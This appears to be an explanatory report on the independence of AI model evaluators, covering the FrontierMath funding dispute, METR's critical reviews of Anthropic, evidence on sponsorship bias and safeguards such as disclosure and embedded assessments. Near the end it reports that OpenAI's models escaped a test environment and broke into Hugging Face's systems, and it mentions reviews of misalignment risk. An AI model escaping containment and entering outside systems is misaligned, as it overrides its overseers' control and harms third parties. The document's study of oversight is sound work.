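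The 50 holdout problems were supposed to provide an independent check, but it was unclear whether they existed yet. Besiroglu's apology implied that they did, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that the team was still developing them. OpenAI was going to receive the problems without the solutions. The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this made the set useless as a check, because OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the problems. If each problem took a specialist three days at $1,000 a day, all 50 solutions would have cost OpenAI only $150,000.

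OpenAI later commissioned 50 harder problems, known as Tier 4 (the original 300 are Tiers 1–3). Epoch AI withheld 20 of these from OpenAI entirely, including the questions, which largely answers Romer's objection for that part of the benchmark. OpenAI's servers still receive the questions whenever Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model on them, as with any test through a developer's API. Epoch AI can avoid sending questions to the developer when it tests open-weight models. To protect the data, it tested a DeepSeek model through Fireworks, an independent hosting company, but frequent errors on that service limited the test to a sample of 100 problems.

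### Why did o3 score 25% and then 10%?

Romer predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. On 18 April 2025, days after OpenAI released the model, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch AI had tested a different version of o3, probably with less computing power, on a different set of problems, but the drop from 25% looked suspicious to people who had just learned about OpenAI's access.

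The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another AI benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was "a different model" tuned for chat and product use. It also said every released setting used less computing than the version it had tested. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI confirmed that the company had adjusted the released model for speed and everyday use, and said its benchmark results might therefore differ.

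The amount of computation probably mattered a great deal. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said in December that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI's tests in spring 2025 allowed 100,000 tokens per problem, according to a table in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit to 1 million because models were increasingly running out of tokens. Epoch AI also suggested in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold.

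Later results show how much these choices can change a score. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 19% of Tier 4 by itself, while a system that used the same model to pursue several lines of work and reviewed the results solved 48%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that the ARC Prize Foundation measured OpenAI's Astra on one of its benchmarks at 63% with the standard tools and 99.9% with a more powerful set.

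The change in problems explains less of the gap between the two scores. OpenAI tested o3 on 180 problems, and it solved 25.2%, or about 45. Epoch AI tested it on 290, and it solved 10%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If the 290 included all of OpenAI's 180, a model that solved only those 45 would still score 15.5%, so the new problems alone probably can't account for the gap.

OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3, which matched the one Epoch AI later found. The gap between Epoch AI's score and OpenAI's higher one is therefore not evidence that OpenAI cheated. If anything, the effect of computing effort on the score is evidence against memorised answers, because a model needs very few tokens to recall an answer it has already seen.

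The headline comparison was still misleading because OpenAI set o3's score under its most demanding settings beside scores of 2% or less that other models had received in ordinary tests. The same problem came up with a smaller model, o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's tests and 11% in Epoch AI's. A commenter on the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that it was hard to find out how well any model did on the benchmark, and thought OpenAI was probably using it, at least indirectly, to guide its work.

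### Have OpenAI's models done better on the problems it has?

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions it had, the models should do better on those problems than on the ones whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several later models.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (best of two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
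| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The GPT-5 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded from the second row that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap statistically significant.

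These results are reassuring but can't rule out a moderate advantage. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, the margin of error for the Tier 1–3 difference is about 15 points either way, so the true advantage could be from zero to 25 points. The 20 secret problems in Tier 4 may also be easier. Epoch AI could check this with models from Google or Anthropic, whose developers have none of the private solutions. If those models also did twice as well on the 20 problems, the secret set would be easier, and OpenAI could have an advantage that the comparison doesn't show.

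The comparison also came too late to check the score that started the dispute, because Epoch AI had not finished the holdout set when OpenAI announced o3.

FrontierMath also had errors unrelated to cheating. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. All the scores above come from the old version, so they are less precise than they look. The errors could provide another test for leaked answers. It would be suspicious if a model often gave the same wrong answers as the old answer key, especially if other developers' models did not.

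### What Epoch AI changed

In January 2025 Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. In June, Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath scores. He committed Epoch AI to owning its future benchmarks and offering all developers access on equal terms, either by publishing the problems or by charging a fee.

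Epoch AI's next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, follows these rules. It consists of problems that no mathematician has solved, so a funder cannot see the solutions in advance. Epoch AI owns the benchmark and sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check whether a proposed solution works. Any organisation can buy access, but OpenAI was the only one that had done so at the launch in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. A buyer can check its attempts as often as it likes, which may help it improve a model. Rivals can do the same on equal terms, but only if they are willing to pay.

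Epoch AI has not stopped working for developers. Its list of collaborations for late 2026 includes eight jobs for four of them:

- OpenAI: the original FrontierMath (2024/25), and a FrontierMath data audit and the Open Problems verifier (both 2026).
- Google DeepMind: a joint report (2024/25), model evaluations (2025) and the FrontierMath test of its AI co-mathematician (2026).
- xAI: model evaluations (2025).
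- Anthropic: a small pilot for a new benchmark (2024).

Epoch AI does not describe the data audit. The audit took place in the same year as the corrections, so OpenAI may have helped to pay for them. Everyone who uses the benchmark benefits from fewer errors, but a developer that pays for an audit also has an interest in which problems the auditor removes. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 38%. Removing seven that it failed would raise its score to 44% without any improvement in the model. Epoch AI did remove seven Tier 4 problems, but nothing suggests that it chose them to help OpenAI, and rivals that had failed the same problems would also have gained.

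The xAI job is the closest of these to a donation of credits. In 2025 xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model and also gave Epoch compute credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish everything. It reported that Grok 4 solved 2% of the Tier 4 problems and that connection errors affected eight of the 48. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a separate Epoch AI report that xAI commissioned, praised the model's long calculations but called some charts in xAI's announcement misleading.

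Google had a similar experience when it commissioned a report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which set a record on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* also described citations the model had invented and its wrong answer to a primary-school word problem. For the 2026 test of the AI co-mathematician, Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves, and Google's developers could not see the problems or watch the system work on them.

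### Money, access and secrecy

No one has documented much harm from the money. It paid for a benchmark that Epoch AI might not otherwise have afforded, and it did not stop Epoch AI from publishing an o3 score less than half of OpenAI's. Epoch AI also criticised xAI and Google in reports that those companies paid for. But these few cases all come from one organisation, which had recently been embarrassed and had good reason to prove its independence. The money may still have influenced which benchmark Epoch AI wrote.

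The data access did more damage because it let OpenAI test its models privately as often as it wanted and announce a record before anyone could check it, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch AI to test theirs. Even without training on the solutions, a company can use such tests to decide which changes to a model to keep. Full disclosure in November 2024 would have warned readers about this advantage but would not have removed it. OpenAI would have had the same advantage if it had received the problems free.

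The secrecy harmed the contributors most, because some might have refused to help an AI company or asked for more money if they had known. It also misled readers, who took FrontierMath for an independent test when they first saw o3's score. OpenAI was responsible for withholding its name, and Epoch AI for accepting that condition and for not telling all its contributors that an AI company was paying. Disclosure would have taken almost no work compared with writing 300 problems.

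Standard credits don't give the developer ownership of the benchmark, access to the answer key or a right to stay anonymous, so accepting them would not cause most of the problems that arose with FrontierMath. An evaluator could still keep the credits secret by leaving them out of its report. An evaluator that depends on credits also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, as Epoch AI does with a repeat client.

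## Does relying on a developer's goodwill soften the findings?

An evaluator that depends on a developer for tokens or private access may write more gently about that developer's models, even if nobody asks it to. METR has described some small compromises of this kind. It has also published severe criticism of a developer that could have cut off its access. Nobody seems to have compared the conclusions of evaluators who receive credits with those of evaluators who pay.

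The general argument comes from Whittaker's essay *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). Whittaker argued that a few companies own the data and computing power that modern AI depends on, which gives them influence over the universities that study AI. She compared this with the American military's influence over science during the Cold War, including its punishment of dissenting researchers, and thought the companies' influence put critical researchers in "a treacherous position". Adan and colleagues take from the essay the idea that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lead to them losing access, even if the company censors nothing.

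Applied to evaluators, the argument has four steps:

1. The evaluator needs continued access to the developer's models.
2. The developer can end that access.
3. The evaluator knows this.
4. It therefore tempers what it publishes.

The last step also assumes that the evaluator thinks criticism makes losing access more likely, and that it cares more about that loss than about what it gives up by softening its findings. If a harsh paragraph raises the chance of losing a $1,000 credit by 20 percentage points, the expected cost is $200, and few researchers would drop their most interesting result for that. The temptation would be much greater if the paragraph endangered access that had taken years to negotiate and that money could not replace.

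### How much does an evaluator need the developer?

An evaluator that loses free tokens for a public model can buy tokens instead, unless the developer also closes its account. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The year of testing in the earlier example would cost $320,000, less than half a percent of that.

METR's real use may be much larger. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's free tokens would be worth "many millions of dollars" if it sold them, but gives no calculation. Even at $5 million a year, METR could probably pay for the tokens from its donations, though it would have to hire fewer researchers.

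METR depends on developers' consent for some access and information, however much money it has. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

METR acknowledged in a fundraising post that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. Several developers provide that access continuously for research, even when METR is not doing an evaluation for them.

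### Twelve projects with less money

Adan and colleagues studied dependence among groups that could not easily afford to end it. They divided control over an evaluation into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to choose the harms, tasks and scoring, and to write up the findings. Infrastructure authority is the power over the resources the evaluation uses. They count an evaluator as having full infrastructure authority over a grant but only partial authority over credits.

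The researchers looked for evaluations from November 2022 to December 2025 concerning African languages, institutions or users. From more than 200 sources, they assessed 47 in detail and included 12 projects. Three of the researchers coded every project separately from public documents, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged a team's independence by whether it could choose, run, repeat and publish its tests without needing the approval or goodwill of a provider or lead institution.

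| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | A multilingual safety test by government institutes; a study of bias in medical models; a study of fetal ultrasound | None in the safety test; not assessed in the two studies |
| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
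| African team | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, all language benchmarks | Partial |
| African team | No models run | A critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in African universities | Assessed only for the critique and the review |
| African team | Partly the team | InkubaLM, a small language model, and its tests | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti's study of sentiment in tweets | High |

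Teams that controlled only the design had at most partial independence. Uhura is the closest to an ordinary recipient of research credits. An African research community designed the benchmark, translated it into six languages and tried it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with free credits from OpenAI. The team published independently, but losing access would have stopped the work. Several of Uhura's co-authors also worked for OpenAI, a closer tie than receiving credits.

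The coding departs from the rule on credits in places. Adan and colleagues rated InkubaLM's infrastructure "partial", as the rule prescribes, because its makers used free Microsoft credits. The three language benchmarks also used providers' credits, but Adan and colleagues rated their infrastructure "external", perhaps because those teams also relied on companies or partners to run the models. This doesn't affect the main result, since all four projects came out as partly independent.

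A bigger problem is that the result is close to circular. Adan and colleagues warn that the link between infrastructure and independence is "partly built into the definitions", because the ability to run and repeat tests is part of what they mean by independence. They think the cases still show that control over design was never enough by itself. But they define partial independence as control over design and publication while relying on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. Any team running its own study on credits fits that definition, so it could not have received a higher rating whatever it published.

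The study is more informative about whether a team can keep testing. All twelve projects ran on time-limited resources, and IrokoBench had to combine five short-term sources of support. None of the five projects that measured models' abilities had documented access to computing for testing the next round of models. A team in that position may never be able to repeat a test that embarrassed a developer, even if it published the first result in full.

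The study has no evidence that any team softened a finding, but it relied on public documents, which would be unlikely to mention a finding that a team had left out. The two highly independent projects used models that their teams had trained or adapted themselves, so they avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is getting a company's permission to test a closed model.

Evaluators can also depend on government institutes. Kenya's AI safety institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 joint test, but the government institute leading that part of the exercise ran them. Canada, a much richer country, also has no documented model runs in any of the three joint exercises that Adan and colleagues examined.

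### What METR left out

METR's account of its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the most direct evidence that an evaluator knows what it could lose and adjusts its behaviour. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit some reports for approval. The four companies had no right to approve this public report, a change METR called "a meaningful improvement", but they had other ways to limit what readers learned.

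Each company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its private information for publication. Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR wrote that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this had affected the project. Its examples were the silent exit and its "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR said it stood by its conclusions despite these effects.

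METR's account confirms the third step of the argument and part of the fourth. The omitted claims are the weakest evidence of softening, because a careful author would leave out poorly supported claims anyway. They would be stronger evidence if METR had kept flattering claims with equally weak support, but its account does not cover whether it did.

Readers may have lost more because METR avoided comparisons. METR had private information from four competitors, and a regulator or customer would want to know which of them had the best safeguards. A ranking would probably have annoyed at least one company, which could then have refused to take part in the next round. METR may also have thought the companies' information differed too much to compare fairly.

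METR was protecting its access and working relationships more than its free tokens. It hoped to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and each company could still have withdrawn even if METR had paid list price for every token. SE Gyges thinks METR's personal connections are a more serious problem than its tokens or its access. Paying for tokens would not change those connections either. Gyges's post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

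### What METR published anyway

METR has published several findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Three METR researchers were as blunt in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training.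 They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

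In November METR published two more pieces on Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The other assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the result, that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

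Anthropic kept giving METR access after the May review. METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Anthropic gave it extensive private data for the November work. SE Gyges wrote in September that METR's staff would know that "if they don't play nice they can simply be kicked out" of Anthropic. METR either did not expect this or was willing to risk it.

These reviews are strong evidence that dependence does not always silence an evaluator, but weaker evidence against mild softening. In October and November, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low but criticised the company's reasoning and safeguards. An evaluator worried about losing access would find that kind of review easier to write than one concluding that the risk was high. But METR might have reached the same view with no access to lose.

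METR's experience may be unusual, too. Anthropic has publicly presented METR as an outside check on its work, so dropping it after a critical review would have attracted attention. A developer could turn down an unknown researcher's next application without anyone noticing. But such a researcher usually has much less to lose and could replace a $1,000 credit with a small grant.

Redactions can also weaken a critical report, even if the evaluator isn't cautious. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to tell readers which important evidence it could not discuss, but readers can't check much of the best evidence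 for those conclusions.

### Sponsorship and conclusions in medicine

Researchers can study this question more systematically in medicine, because most clinical trial reports declare who paid for the trial. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, hundreds of studies since the mid-1990s have compared company-funded trials with others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review that Lisa Bero co-wrote, reviewed 75 such papers on drugs and medical devices, which covered more than 8,000 trials.

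The review's results are risk ratios. A ratio of 1.34 means that sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies. If 60 of 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 80 of 100 sponsored studies would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
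| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms, where the confidence interval is too wide to show a difference in either direction. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment), so careless methods do not explain the pattern.

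The last row of the table is the closest to what critics suspect of AI evaluators, which is that a sponsored author may report the numbers honestly and then describe them too favourably. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, an analysis of animal experiments with cholesterol-lowering drugs, found larger benefits in the studies without company money. Yet the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies, compared with 21 of 28 others. The difference in conclusions could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.99 to 1.60.

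The size of the effect does not carry over to credits, because "sponsored" in the Cochrane review covers much more than gifts, including studies that companies carried out themselves. Companies may also choose to pay for trials of the drugs most likely to succeed, which would produce more favourable results even if every author was completely honest.

The amount of company involvement seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by companies (92%) and in 85 of 106 that also had other funders (80%). Having an author from industry made a similar difference. This is consistent with a small credit having less influence than full sponsorship, but all of these trials had some company money, so the comparison can't show how trials with none would have turned out.

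The best medical parallel to a token credit would be a company that donates the drug for a trial and does nothing else. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, a study of 192 statin trials, found that only 20 of the 95 trials with declared company funding disclosed what the sponsor had done. According to those disclosures, the sponsor had no part in the design or analysis of one trial, and in the other 19 it supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the paper. There were too few disclosures to separate the effect of supplying the drug from the effect of helping to write the paper.

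A sponsor's preferred findings are also less clear in AI than in drug research. A drug company wants its drug to work and to have few side effects. An AI developer may dislike a report that its model can break into company networks, but some customers and investors would take the same report as proof that the model is powerful. An evaluator who wanted to please a developer might therefore exaggerate a model's abilities in one report and play down its dangers in another.

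Evidence from medicine is good reason to suspect that company support can affect conclusions and how they are worded, but it does not show that credits make a favourable report 34% more likely.

### Why published reports can't settle the question

If one evaluator finds ten faults in a model and publishes eight, while another finds eight and publishes all of them, their reports could be identical. A reader would need the first evaluator's notes to learn about the other two faults, and would then have to work out whether the evaluator omitted them to please the developer or because the evidence was poor.

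METR's omissions are public only because METR described them. If a fifth company had joined its pilot and left silently, the published report could have looked the same. A veto is similarly hidden when the evaluator may not disclose it. The October review shows that Anthropic let one critical report be published, but readers cannot know how many reports, if any, developers have blocked under such terms.

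Comparing many reports can reveal a pattern that no single report shows, as it has in medicine, but there are too few AI evaluation reports to do this. Suppose 40% of evaluators who pay for their own tokens reach a harsh conclusion, and 30% of those who receive credits do. A study would need about 350 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 75 system cards in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* contained only about 165 outside evaluations, and evaluators don't always disclose their credits.

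A larger sample would still leave the cause uncertain. Developers choose who receives credits and may prefer friendly evaluators, so recipients might write kinder reports even if the credits changed nobody's mind. Medicine has no reliable way to detect bias in an individual study either. When the Cochrane review came out, Bero told the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

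Drafts would provide better evidence than finished reports. An outsider could compare an evaluator's text before and after the developer read it to see which claims had become weaker or disappeared. This would miss anything the evaluator had decided not to write. To find those omissions, someone would have to interview the evaluators in confidence and ask which findings they had left out and whether they would have published the same findings about a company that gave them nothing.

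## Which safeguards do evaluators use, and what does each one stop?

An evaluator can make some kinds of influence harder, though it can't prove that free tokens left its findings unchanged. Most safeguards work against one kind of influence and do little about the others.

### Refusing money but taking tokens

METR takes no money from AI companies but does accept tokens, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having provided them. Its income comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company ...".

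The bar on employees' donations is important because Anthropic matches its employees' charitable gifts with its own shares, so an engineer's donation could otherwise come with company stock. The phrase "at the direction of" seems to also cover gifts that an employee makes through a charitable fund. As METR states the rule, it does not cover former employees or outside investors, who may own just as much stock.

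METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, which commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. Under its confidentiality policy, METR sorts information about its funding and its relationships with developers into six levels, from public to internally restricted. Staff may comment on a developer only from public information, and should avoid sweeping remarks about what a company's models can't do, except in official communication. These rules protect the secrets developers share with METR, but they also mean the public hears about a developer mainly through METR's official reports.

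METR accepts tokens from AI developers but not cash, so it would turn down $100 from an Anthropic engineer but accept far more than that in tokens from Anthropic. The best defence of this policy is that tokens don't pay salaries. If OpenAI paid a third of an evaluator's staff and then stopped, people would lose their jobs, whereas an evaluator that lost its free OpenAI tokens would have to buy them or test OpenAI's models less. Tokens are also hard to separate from access, because an unreleased model has no list price and METR can't just buy the use of one.

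The best objection to METR's policy of accepting free tokens but refusing grants is that the tokens save it money that it can spend on other things. If METR would otherwise have bought $1 million of tokens, the gift leaves it with $1 million to spend on researchers, just as a cash donation would. Credits are also easier to take back than a grant, which suggests that they are the riskier gift to accept.

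The distinction seems sound for some of the tokens and weak for others. METR uses them for "evaluations, research, and engineering". Tokens for testing the donor's own model are like a car that a manufacturer lends to a reviewer. But when METR uses tokens to write its own software, they replace something it would otherwise have to pay for, which makes them hard to distinguish from money. METR could make its rule more consistent by paying list price for the tokens it uses in engineering, which it can probably afford. It does not publish how the tokens divide between the three uses.

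### Saying exactly who paid

METR disclosed that it received "significant free tokens", but readers can't tell whether these covered a tenth of the testing or nearly all of it. The FrontierMath paper was even vaguer, thanking OpenAI for its "support".

*IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) is much more precise. The team tested eleven AI systems on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts and databases. The paper reports an inference bill (the cost of running the models) of $245.99 and states that no vendor supplied credits, so readers can see that the team did not depend on a donor. The amount is also useful because it is only about a quarter of a standard $1,000 award. The team's software logged the cost as the tests ran, so the disclosure took hardly any extra work.

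Even this team withheld the name of the company that hosted one model, Qwen3.6-27B, because that company's terms prohibit benchmarking. The researchers acknowledge that only that result is impossible for an outsider to reproduce, even in principle. A statement about credits also leaves out other interests, such as the researchers' employment. All three work at Iterate.ai, which sells AI software to businesses.

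Evaluators already have places to put such a statement. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, proposes that evaluators signal any potential conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist for describing how an evaluation was done, with headings for the auditor's identity and access to resources, among others. Evaluators can add the details to an existing report or system card. For credits, a full entry would give:

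- **Donor:** the company, and the date of the gift.
- **Amount:** the value at list price, and how much the evaluator used.
- **Models:** which models the credits could pay for, which ones the evaluator tested with them, and who paid for the others.
- **Conditions:** any right to see drafts, use the data or publicise the work.
- **Expiry:** the end date, whether the donor can withdraw the credits sooner, and whether the evaluator has applied for more.

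The evaluator in the earlier budget example could state in a few lines that the developers of A and B each gave $12,000 for tests of their own model, and that it paid $2,000 itself for the short test of C. Readers would then know why C was missing from the long-test ranking. The evaluator should also mention any pending application to A's developer, because the hope of a second award could influence it more than gratitude for the first.

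Disclosure doesn't remove a donor's influence. A reader who learns that a model's developer supported the evaluation still can't tell how much to adjust the model's score, if at all.

### Common standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, published a standard in 2025 called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, helped write the standard and has explained publicly how it meets the main conditions.

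| Condition in AEF-1 | How SecureBio meets it |
|---|---|
| Enough access and resources | It tests models close to the version for release, requests versions without safety training or filters, and reports publicly if its access was too limited |
| Few conflicts of interest | It discloses whether the developer paid, refuses pay that depends on results, and gives developers no control over its work |
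| Freedom of analysis | It chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public reports |
| Transparent methods and results | It lists the tests, tools, settings and model versions, and how long it had access |
| Protection of sensitive information | It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, and states whether any redaction affects its conclusions |

SecureBio is less strict than METR about accepting cash. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which in its reports.

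Its published practices cover funding but don't mention free tokens. Credits would come under its general promise to disclose other potential conflicts, but an evaluator with a similar promise could decide in good faith that tokens didn't count. Requiring evaluators to disclose donated model use as if it were money would remove that ambiguity. Free tokens can help an evaluator meet the first condition, because more tokens allow more thorough tests, but they make the second condition harder to meet.

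Recusal, keeping people with a personal interest out of an assessment, is one of the disputed parts of AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the standard requires disclosure when a competitor owns an evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling one, and that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator co-founded the developer with his sister and gave her his shares when he left. During the assessment, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

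Bak-Coleman's point about future access matters most for credits. A ban on results-based pay stops a developer from promising $10,000 in credits for a good score, but an evaluator may still expect a good score to help its next application. Evaluators can't solve this with their own standard, because the developer decides who gets the next award. A developer could help by granting two years of credits at the start, or by deciding on renewal before it sees the results.

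The AI Evaluator Forum has since set conditions for embedded assessors, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. More than 100 signatories to its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) call for assessors that no frontier company owns or governs and that have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The signatories also rule out any payment or other reward that depends on the findings. That would exclude both a bonus for a good report and a bounty for each fault, which would give the assessor a reason to exaggerate. The condition on other business could affect assessors that also sell products, such as Apollo Research, which offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. Under this condition, Apollo could not assess a company that was also a major Watcher customer.

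Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest two safeguards against the influence of job offers and friendships. Assessors could wait for a set period before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors, and organisations could send different people to successive reviews. Nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing have similar rules. A waiting period makes job offers less tempting but assessors harder to recruit. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical because so few people have the necessary skills.

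### Written publication rights

A developer usually can't stop researchers from publishing work on a public model, but it can demand a say over what assessors reveal if it lets them into its offices. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. It could therefore have removed nearly everything the visitors had learned. The published report did include methods and evidence, and explained the significance of the redactions.

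Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed narrower limits. A developer could remove information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, a security risk or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. Under the terms described in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

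OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, all four can publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

A developer that gives up its veto makes a real concession, since Anthropic held one over METR's critical October review. Redaction is harder to limit, because much of what happens inside an AI company can be called "commercially sensitive". For example, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors state whether redactions affect their conclusions.

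A delay can also do harm, since a report published three months late may describe a model the developer has already replaced. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor who hopes to keep working with the company may find it hard to refuse. A fixed period for the developer's comments, after which the assessor may publish, would reduce that pressure.

The main dispute since November has been about access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the planned investigations are valuable, but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and doesn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may be right about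 the Accord, but fears that it is backing away from the stronger promise.

The agreed scope also matters for publication, because the right to publish every finding is worth less if the developer decides what the assessor may examine. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant requests for relevant information by default and to explain any refusal to the assessor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the OpenAI agreement, warned that the assessments "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

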